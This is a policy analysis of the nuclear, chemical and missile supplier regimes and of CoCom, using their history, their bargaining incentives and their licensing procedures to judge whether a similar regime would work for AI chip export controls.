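# Nuclear, missile and chemical supplier groups as a model for AI chip controls

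## The supplier groups and the chip controls compared with them

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime are informal groups of exporting states, known as multilateral export control regimes or supplier regimes. Their members agree on common rules for selling goods that could help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles that carry them, and each member applies those rules through its own national law. All three groups date from the 1970s and 1980s, and AI has given people a new reason to study them. A handful of countries supply the chips used to train advanced AI systems, and the United States restricts sales of those chips mainly to keep them from China. A chip control could instead be based on the dangers of AI itself, whoever the buyer is, and the weapons-related groups are the closest precedent for such a control.

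An export control is a legal duty to get a government's permission before sending something abroad. The government publishes a control list, and a company that wants to ship a listed item applies for a licence, stating what the item is, who will receive it and how they will use it. Officials assess the buyer, the declared use and the chance that the goods will end up somewhere else, then grant or refuse the licence. Most trade doesn't go through this procedure. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) cites European Commission figures showing that in 2022 controls covered 2% of the European Union's exports and governments refused 0.04% of all exports, or about a fiftieth of the controlled part.

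Some listed items, such as gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, have an obvious purpose. Dual-use items are harder to control because they have both civilian and weapons uses. Certain pumps, valves and lasers, for example, are used in many ordinary industries but can also be used in a bomb programme. Banning their sale would damage legitimate trade, and selling them freely would equip weapons builders, so governments decide case by case. But a buyer whom Germany turns away can try Japan, so suppliers have an interest in common rules.

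### The events behind the three groups

Nuclear export rules start from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Article III.2, no party may provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards.

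The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". Starting in 1971, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to decide what the phrase covered. They produced a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers the demand for safeguards. According to its own papers in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Zangger Committee now has 39 members, all parties to the treaty, and its decisions have no force in international law.

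Article III.2 does not cover technology, such as the design information for a reactor, or dual-use goods, as Tropepi (2026) pointed out on behalf of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's chair in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*. It also requires safeguards only on the particular items supplied, so a country outside the treaty could buy one reactor under inspection and run another without inspection.

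In May 1974 India, which has never joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. The next year seven suppliers began meeting in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. France was particularly important because it had not joined the NPT and so sat outside the Zangger Committee. Reitmann counts bringing such suppliers under common rules among the new group's aims. The London group published its guidelines in 1978 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the group neither rules on individual licences nor checks whether members apply the guidelines accurately.

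The Australia Group was formed in response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran. In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used these weapons and had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several governments then restricted exports of such chemicals, but the controls differed from country to country and buyers soon tried to get around them, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Australia proposed a meeting to harmonize the national rules, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. The members extended the group's work to biological weapons in 1991. By its June 2026 plenary, the group had 42 countries and the European Union as members (Australia Group 2026). Members take on no legally binding obligations towards the group, according to its *Introduction*, but all of them belong to the treaties that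 ban chemical and biological weapons.

Several events led to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India tested its SLV-3 rocket in July 1980, and a German company tested a rocket in Libya in 1981. These were among the events that alarmed the US government, according to *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga 1994). Bowen (1997) adds Israel and Taiwan to the countries whose home-built rockets worried American officials. From 1982 to 1987, the United States negotiated with the rest of the Group of Seven (G7), the large industrial democracies, and the talks produced the first multilateral arrangement against the spread of missiles. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995) gives a first-hand account of the negotiations. The regime started with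 the G7 countries and now has 35 members, called "partners". The latest to join was India, in 2016. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding with no means of verifying what its partners do.

The three groups have the same loose legal form but quite different bases in treaty law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could build on a treaty that already set out suppliers' obligations. The Australia Group met for eight years before governments concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, although the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned the use of chemical weapons. The MTCR has no comparable treaty to build on, because no general treaty forbids states to own missiles. A supplier group for AI chips would start in much the same position as the MTCR.

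### AI chips and the difference a named target makes

AI chips are processors that carry out enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. Developers link many thousands of them in data centres to train and run large models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory used with them. The factories depend on machines that very few firms can build. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and American and Japanese companies make most of the other specialised tools. The United States has increasingly restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors since 2018. In October 2022 it introduced much broader controls on AI chips and the tools for making them, aimed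 chiefly at China.

The older groups instead use target-neutral controls, which are based on the item and the harm it could do and name no country. For instance, the MTCR's strictest rules apply to any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whether the buyer is a partner or an outsider. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls such controls "country-agnostic" and distinguishes them from trade sanctions, which single out one state or buyer to change its behaviour.

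An adversary-based coalition, by contrast, is a group of suppliers that work together to deny goods to a named rival. One was CoCom, the committee through which Western governments withheld strategic goods from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The Soviet Union was CoCom's main target even as it and the United States were both founding participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Today's chip controls are drafted partly in technical terms, describing chips by measures such as computing power, but their purpose is adversary-based. According to SIPRI, the United States wants to keep its technological lead and to stop China from using US technology to advance its military.

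Governments that adopt target-neutral rules can still have particular states in mind. India's 1974 nuclear test prompted the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the group's official history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), attributes the explosion only to "a non-nuclear-weapon State". The next page attributes Iraq's secret programme to one unnamed party to the treaty. Members are blunter in private, and sometimes in public. The Australia Group announced in June 2026 that its members had discussed weapons activities in and by Russia, Iran and North Korea. Almost all the licences that Nuclear Suppliers Group members have refused were also for one kind of state, those with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

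In practice, the two types differ in what a refused state can do to change its position. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has asked any non-nuclear-weapon state that wants major nuclear goods to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all its nuclear material and facilities, not only the imported ones. This condition is demanding, but a government can meet it. Missile controls provide an even better example. South Korea and India were among the countries that worried Washington around 1980, and both are now MTCR partners, South Korea since 2001. A policy of staying ahead of China leaves China no such route, because no inspection it accepted would serve that aim.

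Many governments dispute that the older groups are neutral. The NPT allows some states to keep nuclear weapons but not others, and developing countries have long complained that export controls limit their access to technology. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) notes that China has brought three resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology to the UN General Assembly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) answers that it applies a "common, non-discriminatory standard". Reitmann adds that two UN documents from 2022, a report by the Secretary-General and a review of national weapons controls, contained no evidence that export controls needlessly hinder peaceful trade. The low refusal rates support that defence on the volume of trade, but they don't address the objection that sellers are writing rules for buyers who had no say in them. A rule can therefore be "target-neutral" in how it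 works even if some of those affected think it unfair.

Safety-based chip controls would be target-neutral in this sense. They would limit AI chips or chipmaking tools because of dangers from AI itself, such as a system that its developers cannot control, and an American or Dutch buyer could pose that danger as well as a Chinese one. The MTCR's partners affirm that membership does not entitle them to one another's technology. A chip regime that followed the same principle would have to restrict sales between friendly countries, which the present controls largely avoid.

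### Four meanings of durability

All three groups still meet, so in the plainest sense they have lasted. That sense is too thin to be much use to anyone who wants to copy them. Durability can mean four things:

- the group survives;
- its members comply with the agreed rules;
- its control lists stay current;
- states outside the group follow its rules.

A group can do well on one of these and badly on another because each depends on different conditions. Survival is easy because none of the three groups imposes binding obligations or decides licences collectively, so a government that dislikes a rule can remain a member and interpret the rule its own way. Compliance is harder because turning down sales costs money. All three groups decide by consensus, so a single government can block an update to a list. Outsiders copy the lists when that suits them, and they can copy an outdated list as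 easily as a current one.

Of the supplier groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group is the clearest example of one that survived without doing much. According to the IAEA document, it was inactive between 1978 and 1991, although its guidelines remained in place. In that period Iraq, a party to the NPT, bought dual-use goods for a clandestine weapons programme, and because the guidelines did not cover those goods, a supplier could have helped without breaking any rule. The members added guidelines for dual-use goods and the condition of full-scope safeguards only in 1992. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, argues from newly released archives that the group was incomplete in the 1970s and became a functional regime only in the 1990s, and looks to France to explain the delay. If that is right, dating the group from 1975 overstates how long it has functioned by about fifteen years.

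Non-compliance has not ended the group either. Russia supplied nuclear fuel and equipment to India between the late 1990s and 2007, and in 2004 China claimed a right to supply reactors to Pakistan. Both countries relied on exceptions in the guidelines that other members thought did not apply, and both remain members. More recently, Reitmann reports, members have shared less information as relations between them have worsened, and officials who do not know which exports another country has refused may apply the same guidelines differently.

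The evidence on whether the Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps its lists current is mixed. SIPRI reports that Russia has been vetoing new control list items in the group and in the MTCR. Russia has done the same in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a fourth regime, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. But Tropepi told the NPT's review conference in May 2026 that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had adopted list changes after its plenaries of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Both accounts can be true if the group approves corrections but not additions. The 2025 change that the group presented that month is consistent with this, because it amended an existing entry for turboexpanders (machines that cool gas by letting it expand). However, meetings are confidential, so outsiders cannot see which proposals failed.

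According to Brockmann, the Australia Group has been able to agree on list changes more consistently than any of the other regimes. It is also the only one without Russia as a member, and like-minded members reach consensus more easily. But its membership has stagnated, and it has gone ten years without a major reform.

More countries use the groups' control lists than belong to the groups. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, of 2004, obliges every state to maintain effective controls on weapons-related goods, and adopting an existing list is far less work than writing one. The EU builds the groups' lists into its own law, and many other countries copy the EU's version. Far fewer states are formal adherents, which declare that they will follow a group's guidelines without joining it. The MTCR's *Membership* page names four: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. All but Kazakhstan are in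 the EU and apply its version of the lists anyway. Albania and Montenegro declared adherence to the Australia Group in 2025, the first states to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier. Declarations are also weak evidence of conduct. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists its adherents on its website, but neither the group nor its members check whether those states comply.

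## Why competing suppliers agree to withhold sales

A government that refuses an export licence costs one of its own companies an order, and a company in another country may then fill it. Whether the refusal is worth that loss depends on four things, which fit into a short inequality. Refusing pays a supplier when

p × h + s > g

Here g is the profit from the sale, h is the harm to that supplier if the buyer builds the weapon, and p is the chance that refusal stops the buyer. The last term, s, is the value of what partners offer for refusing or threaten for selling, such as aid, fuel contracts or sanctions.

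To derive this, suppose the buyer is sure to succeed once it has the goods. A supplier that sells earns g and suffers h. A supplier that refuses earns nothing from the sale and still suffers h if the buyer succeeds without it, which happens with probability 1 − p. Refusing therefore avoids an expected loss of p × h and gains s, but forgoes g. This supplier counts only its own losses, so the calculation excludes harm to other countries.

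To illustrate what coordination can do, suppose a sale is worth 100 to whichever supplier makes it. If the buyer succeeded, a leading power would suffer harm of 400 and one of its allies would suffer harm of 100. A refusal has a 0.1 chance of stopping the buyer if each supplier decides alone, but a 0.6 chance if they all refuse together.

| Supplier | p × h, deciding alone | p × h, coordinating | Choice when s = 0 |
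|---|---|---|---|
| Leading power (h = 400) | 40 | 240 | Sells alone, refuses if others do |
| Ally (h = 100) | 10 | 60 | Sells either way |

Coordination makes refusing the sale worthwhile for the leading power but not for the ally, which would give up 100 to avoid an expected loss of 60. The ally refuses only if s is more than 40. The leading power can afford that because joint refusal leaves it 140 better off than making the sale itself. But it may have to pay well over 40, because an ally that knows its refusal is needed can demand most of the 140. Without coordination, the ally would need more than 90 to refuse, and the leading power would have no gain from which to pay it.

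### What a harm-based rationale changes

Target-neutral controls address harms that fall on many states, so h tends to be spread more evenly. Suppose the same total harm of 500 falls equally on the two suppliers, 250 each. Joint refusal is now worth 150 to each of them, which is more than the sale, so neither has to be paid to take part. But a lone refusal is worth only 25, so each will still sell if it expects the other to. Each supplier therefore needs some assurance that nobody else is secretly taking the order.

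A government's stated reason for withholding a sale doesn't change g, because a reactor contract is worth the same to the company that loses it whether the government cites a named enemy or a danger to everyone. The reason also doesn't directly change p, which depends on how many other suppliers there are and whether the buyer can make the item itself.

Restating a control's purpose in neutral terms also has a limited effect on h, because it doesn't make anyone more exposed to the danger. The harm has to be shared in fact, and the supplier has to believe that it is. Even nuclear weapons, the obvious candidate for a universal danger, don't fully meet this condition.

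### Why states supply anyway

France gave Israel sensitive nuclear help from 1959 to 1965, and other governments have made similar transfers since. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2010) explains these transfers by the uneven effects of nuclear weapons on strong and weak states. It calls a state "powerful" if it could invade the country seeking the bomb. Once that country has the bomb, the powerful state can no longer invade or credibly threaten it. The powerful state is also more likely to be drawn into regional crises, has to spend more on diplomacy and intelligence, and has less to offer allies that can now protect themselves. A state that could never have invaded suffers almost none of these harms. It may even gain if the new weapon constrains a stronger rival, in which case its h is below zero.

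Kroenig predicts that states are more likely to give nuclear help when they are weak relative to the recipient, when the two share an enemy, and when the supplier does not depend on a superpower for its security. Dependence matters because a government that relies on American protection has a lot to lose by angering Washington. An earlier article with the same title, Kroenig (2009), tested the argument on a data set of sensitive nuclear transfers. The suppliers' strategic position mattered most, and the data did not support economic explanations.

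Civilian nuclear exports follow a related pattern. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He argues that governments use civilian nuclear aid to strengthen allies, to court the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. The superpowers also used nuclear aid to compete with each other. According to *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), Soviet attempts to shame the United States helped bring about Atoms for Peace, the American nuclear assistance programme announced in 1953, and Moscow then tried to outdo it with its own programme.

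So g must include political gains as well as profit. This makes restraint harder to secure, because partners can compensate a government for a cancelled contract more easily than for a lost political relationship.

### Gheorghe's account of the nuclear market

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that a buyer with several possible suppliers can play them off against one another. With ten suppliers, of which four bid at a time, it can choose among 210 different sets of bidders. Competition lowers the price, improves the product and loosens the conditions of sale, since a supplier that insists on strict inspections may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Even a buyer negotiating with a single supplier benefits, because both sides know that other suppliers are available.

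The great powers are the "thwarters" in this market. They try to stop the bidding by organising the suppliers into a cartel with common rules. The most important rule keeps enrichment and reprocessing plants, which produce the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, almost entirely off the market. The cartel allows reactor sales under inspection.

In Gheorghe's theory, the great powers' ability to organise such a cartel depends on their number and how intensely they compete. A single dominant power has no rival to consult and can pressure everyone else. Two powers can organise a cartel if their rivalry is mild, because each can discipline the suppliers in its own camp. With three or more, coordination is harder and each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Intense rivalry makes a cartel harder to organise in every case.

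To test this, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using sources in eight languages. The results fall into three periods:

- From 1945 to 1974, with two superpowers in intense rivalry, seven states acquired nuclear weapons.
- From 1975 to 1990, with the rivalry milder, two more did.
- From 1991 to 2014, with the United States dominant, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up.

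Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell steeply after 1975, and the few that went ahead came with strict safeguards.

The three country studies show how the bargaining worked, with India as the example of an open market. In July 1955, while the United States was arranging to build a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then let the Americans wonder what the Soviet Union had offered. India gained even more by making Western allies compete with each other. It signed a cooperation agreement with France in 1951 and made sure that other potential suppliers heard about the negotiations. A British official worried that Britain was "running a bad third", and in 1955 Britain provided the designs for India's first research reactor on better terms than France's. The plant that separated the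 plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test drew on American technology.

South Korea later tried to buy the means to build a bomb, with less success. It began looking after President Nixon announced that America's allies would have to do more for their own defence, and it asked Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. The United States first proposed a shared regional reprocessing centre, which the South Koreans welcomed because it gave them another offer to bargain with. The Americans then turned to the suppliers. France agreed to withdraw if it was compensated. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea dropped the French deal, and the United States threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold. In January 1976 South Korea began to back down.

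France's position looks very much like that of the ally in the worked example. It had little to fear from a South Korean bomb and stood to lose a contract, so fear alone didn't persuade it, and the United States supplied the rest of the incentive. But the outcome was mainly due to American pressure on two suppliers and one buyer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group can have played only a small part, because its guidelines dated only from that same January.

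Romania fits Gheorghe's theory less well. In the 1960s it invited bids from half a dozen Western countries. A Canadian official who saw his own side's terms asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Canada won the contract. Romania also wanted hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from used fuel. In 1978 it bought them from a French company, which offered a better price and less intrusive inspections than an American competitor. France was by then a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was meant to prevent this kind of undercutting. Seven years later Romanian scientists used the hot cells to extract plutonium. Gheorghe attributes the end of Romania's ambitions to the stronger controls after 1991, though the overthrow of Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 had already removed the leader who pursued them.

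The group may not have been the "highly effective" cartel that Gheorghe describes for 1975 to 1990. It was inactive for most of that period. Gheorghe also counts sales of whole facilities but not components, and Iraq bought components and dual-use goods for its secret programme in those years. In her model, a single member can stop a transfer by objecting, but the real group does not rule on individual sales.

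Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, proposes two other explanations for the same trends. Treaties and norms against nuclear weapons accumulated over the decades, regardless of the balance of power. Suppliers also learned from experience. They shared technology freely in the 1950s because they underestimated the danger, and India's test led them to raise their estimate of h in the inequality. If suppliers have learned a lasting lesson, they should stay careful as American dominance fades, whereas Gheorghe expects them to start competing again and cites Saudi Arabia's efforts to play reactor suppliers off against each other. Her data end in 2014, so they cannot show which prediction is right.

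### How two rivals came to cooperate

Neither superpower could have closed the nuclear market alone. If the United States had restrained its allies while the Soviet Union armed its own, the United States would have angered its allies without closing the market. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses game theory to model how the two superpowers overcame this problem.

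Scholars had usually described the Non-Proliferation Treaty as either a grand bargain or a cartel. In a grand bargain, states without nuclear weapons willingly agree not to acquire them, in return for the same promise from their neighbours and access to civilian technology. In a cartel, strong states keep weak ones disarmed. The model combines the two. Most states comply because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. A few would arm anyway, and if they succeeded, their neighbours would want to follow. The superpowers have to coerce those few, and they can do so only because there aren't many. This coercion makes it safe for the other states to comply.

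Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, explain that collusion divided the burden of enforcement between the superpowers and protected each from being exploited by the other. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' willingness to accept this burden to their experience with newly nuclear allies, France on one side and China on the other, which had become much harder to manage. Their evidence comes from records of the treaty negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. The reactions matched their model's predictions.

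The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the motive in the same forum. He argues that the Soviet Union worried more about West Germany than about China, and that the decisive change was its catching up with the United States in strategic weapons. In his view, once each could destroy the other, both wanted to stabilise Europe, partly by limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Mutual vulnerability is much rarer among rivals than trouble with allies, so if Nuti is right, the arrangement would be harder to repeat.

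In the nuclear case, the Soviet Union could join because the rule was not aimed at it. Its joining removed a large alternative supplier, which raised p for everyone else. This is the main advantage of a target-neutral rule, and it isn't apparent from the inequality alone.

### Common rules and separate deals

In the worked example, the leading power had to compensate an ally for withholding sales. It could offer every supplier the same terms or negotiate with each one separately. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models this choice in dealing with states that are deciding whether to give up nuclear weapons, and much of its logic also applies to suppliers deciding whether to give up sales.

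A uniform treaty saves on negotiation, but its terms have to satisfy the most reluctant state it covers, so it pays every other state more than it needs to join. Separate deals pay each state just enough, but the founders have to negotiate each one. Suppose three states need 10, 20 and 90 to join, and each negotiation costs 15 (again, the numbers are only illustrative). One treaty for the first two states costs 55 (20 for each state plus 15 for the negotiation), while separate deals cost 60. Extending the treaty to the third state would raise the total to 285, while adding a separate deal for that state would raise it to only 160. If the third state's membership is worth less than the extra 105, the founders do better to leave it out, and perhaps to punish it so that others are not tempted to stay out too.

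Verdier finds all three groups among the treaty's early members and holdouts. Mexico and Senegal ratified quickly on the general terms. South Korea and Taiwan needed American promises and threats. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out. A statistical test of when states ratified supports this finding. A long-running rivalry with a neighbour lowered the rate of ratification by 41%, and a superpower's guarantee of protection raised it by 71%. In Latin America, however, members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, ratified more slowly than other states. Verdier has no firm explanation for this.

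Verdier's history of the suppliers is much less favorable to them than Gheorghe's. Until 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel, which let them demand full-scope safeguards from their customers without needing other suppliers to agree. When the near-monopoly ended, the suppliers split. The United States, Canada and Australia, which controlled most of the uranium, wanted tight rules, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium wanted to build fuel plants for any paying customer. The group stopped meeting, and between 1977 and 1991 states ratified the treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after. Ratification is only an indirect sign of supplier behavior, and other events of those years may have slowed it. Still, Verdier's chronology matches the group's own account of its inactivity.

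A common list is rarely enough because the same rules burden some suppliers much more than others. Canada had no reprocessing plants to sell, so it could support a ban on them with little to lose, while for France the ban meant giving up a promising export. Suppliers usually even out these burdens through separate deals.

### CoCom and what its long life proves

Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. It began work in Paris in January 1950, a quarter of a century before the nuclear supplier group first met. Its embargo on the Soviet bloc soon covered China as well. Its members eventually numbered 17 and included Japan, Australia and all the NATO countries of the time except Iceland. No treaty established it. The members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial items. A member that wanted to sell a listed item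 to a controlled country usually had to ask the others for an exception, which any of them could veto.

CoCom's members shared a fear of the Soviet Union, and their leading power, the United States, was willing to pay for cooperation. Western Europe lay within reach of the Soviet army, so h was high for most members, though Europeans also had more trade with the East to lose. Much of Europe was still rebuilding with American aid in 1951, when Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. As the aid ran down and fear eased, the Europeans asked for shorter lists of controlled goods and got them in 1954. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter rules that applied to China, and other members followed.

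Some companies cheated. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied the computer controls. After the sale became public in 1987, Congress sanctioned both companies, and Japan and Norway tightened their enforcement. The threat of losing the American market had replaced aid as the incentive to comply.

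The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and CoCom closed at the end of March 1994. By then its members wanted Russia as a trading partner. In 1996 they joined Russia and other former opponents in founding the Wassenaar Arrangement, which under its founding document is not directed against any state. The arrangement is much weaker than CoCom. Members share information about certain sales and refusals, but they no longer have their strongest means of control, a veto over one another's exports.

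CoCom lasted about 45 years. In 2026 the Australia Group is 41 years old, the MTCR is 39, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group is 51 but was inactive for about 13 of those years. Longevity therefore doesn't yet favour the neutral regimes. CoCom also did better on compliance in one respect, because it examined individual sales, which the members of the three neutral groups have never agreed to allow.

The comparison shows that the two kinds of group can end differently. CoCom lost its purpose when its target disappeared, but the nuclear group came out of the same upheaval with stronger rules because the danger it dealt with remained, as Iraq had just shown. The group's neutral purpose may not be the only reason. The end of the Cold War also left the United States with no equal, and Washington used that position to press for the stronger rules.

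### Fear, concentration and pressure

Three explanations of supplier restraint recur in this history, and each corresponds to one term of the inequality. Shared fear raises h. A concentrated market raises p, because buyers have fewer alternatives. Pressure from great powers is s.

Fear of proliferation largely explains when suppliers agreed to restrict sales. India's nuclear test came a year before the first London meeting, and the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme came a year before the 1992 rules. Fear does not explain as well which suppliers held back. They all knew about India's test, but France and West Germany at first resisted joining the new group, and France kept negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Kroenig's argument that proliferation harms some suppliers more than others accounts for this difference.

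Concentration mattered too, as the loss of the fuel monopoly in 1977 shows. Having few suppliers makes an agreement easier to organise and police, but doesn't produce restraint unless someone organises it. In the early 1950s only seven countries had much to sell: the two superpowers, Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden. India still got them to bid against each other. The London group also began with seven governments, but by 1975 the two most powerful of them had decided to cooperate.

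Pressure best explains which suppliers gave way. It explains why France retreated from the South Korean sale, and Gheorghe credits American and Soviet pressure with bringing France and West Germany into the group at all. Bell and colleagues (2023) likewise put American military, economic and nuclear-industrial power first among the foundations of US success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But pressure lasts only as long as the great power has nothing more urgent to do. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help, and under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush it continued military aid until 1990 while Pakistan worked on a bomb.

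Fear and pressure are also connected. The United States pressed other suppliers because it had the most to lose from the spread of nuclear weapons, so its high h raised s for the others. Such pressure works only on suppliers that depend on the country applying it. Others must want the agreement themselves, as the Soviet Union did. Macdonald asks in the 2017 forum whether a rising China would be as willing to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union was. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned that competition among the United States, Russia and China was eroding the cooperation that had supported the nuclear regime.

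## How a control list turns into a refused export licence

### One application from request to refusal

Suppose a German company receives an order for a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms and molecules by their mass. Hospitals and chemistry laboratories use them routinely. A model that can handle atoms as heavy as uranium can also measure how enriched a uranium sample is, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group has put these models on its dual-use list. Suppose also that the buyer is a research institute in a country that has not joined the NPT and runs a reactor without inspections.

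The company finds the instrument on the EU's control list, which copies the group's entry, and applies for a licence. Under the group's dual-use guidelines, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), German officials should first get a statement from the institute of how and where it will use the instrument, and an assurance that it won't use it to make a nuclear explosive or in nuclear work that is not subject to IAEA inspection. Because the institute's country does not follow the guidelines, Germany also needs a promise that nobody will pass the instrument on to a third country without Germany's consent.

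The officials then weigh nine factors, including whether the country belongs to the NPT or a similar treaty, whether the instrument suits the stated use, and whether the buyer has a history of secret purchases. Suppose the institute says it wants to test drinking water but has asked for a model specialised for uranium. The officials conclude that there is an "unacceptable risk of diversion", the guidelines' ground for refusal, and turn the application down.

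So far the group has decided what belongs on the list and what officials should consider, but Germany alone has judged the buyer. The other two groups divide the work in the same way, and their guidelines leave each decision to the government's "sole and sovereign" judgment. Governments can even choose when a new rule takes effect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group told the NPT's review conference in May 2026 that it announces list changes every year and sends them to the IAEA for publication every three years, and that each government chooses whether to act on the announcement or the publication. One member could therefore have applied a 2023 change that same year, while another could have waited until the IAEA published it in April 2026.

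After the refusal, Germany sends the other members a denial notification. The United States runs the group's information-sharing system, according to the group's account in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' briefing book. If the institute then tries a Japanese manufacturer, Japan has to consult Germany first but may still approve the sale. If Japan refuses too, the two notices affect the institute's whole country, because suppliers are supposed to be especially restrained about selling sensitive nuclear technology to a state where more than one member has active denial notifications against local buyers.

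### The nuclear group's two sets of guidelines

The mass spectrometer falls under Part 2 of the guidelines, which covers dual-use goods. Part 1 covers the trigger list: nuclear material, reactors, the heavy water that some reactors need, and plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel, along with the related technology. Governments have to interpret the trigger list because it is illustrative, whereas the dual-use list is definitive and its entries are narrow and technical. The narrower entries make sense because a loosely worded entry for pumps or lasers would catch much ordinary trade, while hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry buys a reactor vessel.

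Before a trigger-list item can be exported, the buyer's government must give a formal assurance that it won't be used to make any nuclear explosive. If the buyer is in a non-nuclear-weapon state, paragraph 4 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) also requires that state to have full-scope safeguards in force.

Several suppliers had wanted this condition from the beginning. Stewart found in the British archives that before the London group's September 1975 meeting, officials counted four of the seven governments in favour and expected two more to follow if France agreed. France refused, partly because it regarded any link between export policy and the NPT as discriminatory. Britain explored a "contamination" rule, under which any facility that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards, but the Americans doubted it would work. As a result,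 the guidelines published in 1978 called for safeguards only on what suppliers sold, not on the rest of the buyer's programme.

The members adopted the full condition at their Warsaw plenary in 1992, the year France joined the NPT. A committee of the treaty's 1990 review conference had recommended the condition.

The condition has two built-in exceptions. A supplier may send items that are essential for the safe operation of an existing safeguarded facility. The condition also doesn't apply to agreements made on or before 3 April 1992. For a government that accepted the guidelines later, the cut-off is its date of acceptance, so a new member can still carry out its old contracts. In 2008 the members also lifted the condition for India.

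The strictest rules apply to enrichment and reprocessing plants. The recipient must belong to the NPT and comply with it fully, and must not be under IAEA investigation for a serious breach of its safeguards agreement. It must also follow the group's guidelines and meet standards for security and safety. On top of full-scope safeguards, it normally needs an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. For an enrichment plant, suppliers should seek a binding promise from the buyer not to enrich uranium beyond 20%, far below the level that weapons designers prefer. They should also try to deliver established enrichment technology in a form that the buyer can't copy to build another plant.

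### The Australia Group's five lists

The Australia Group has five lists:

- ingredients for chemical weapons, known as precursors;
- dual-use equipment for making chemicals, with the related technology and software;
- dual-use biological equipment, with the related technology and software;
- human and animal pathogens and toxins;
- plant pathogens.

All Australia Group members require export licences for 89 chemical weapons precursors, according to the group's *Activities*. Many of these chemicals are also used to make products such as pesticides and plastics, so officials can't decide which sales to stop from the list alone.

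Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government has grounds to refuse an export if it judges that the goods are intended for chemical or biological weapons or sees a significant risk of diversion. The guidelines have no equivalent of the full-scope safeguards condition. The group could hardly have adopted one for biology, because the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate.

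The guidelines also deal with some obvious ways round the lists. A listed component is still controlled inside an unlisted machine if it is the machine's principal element and can feasibly be removed. The controls also cover complete plants of any size designed to produce a listed precursor or a weapons agent.

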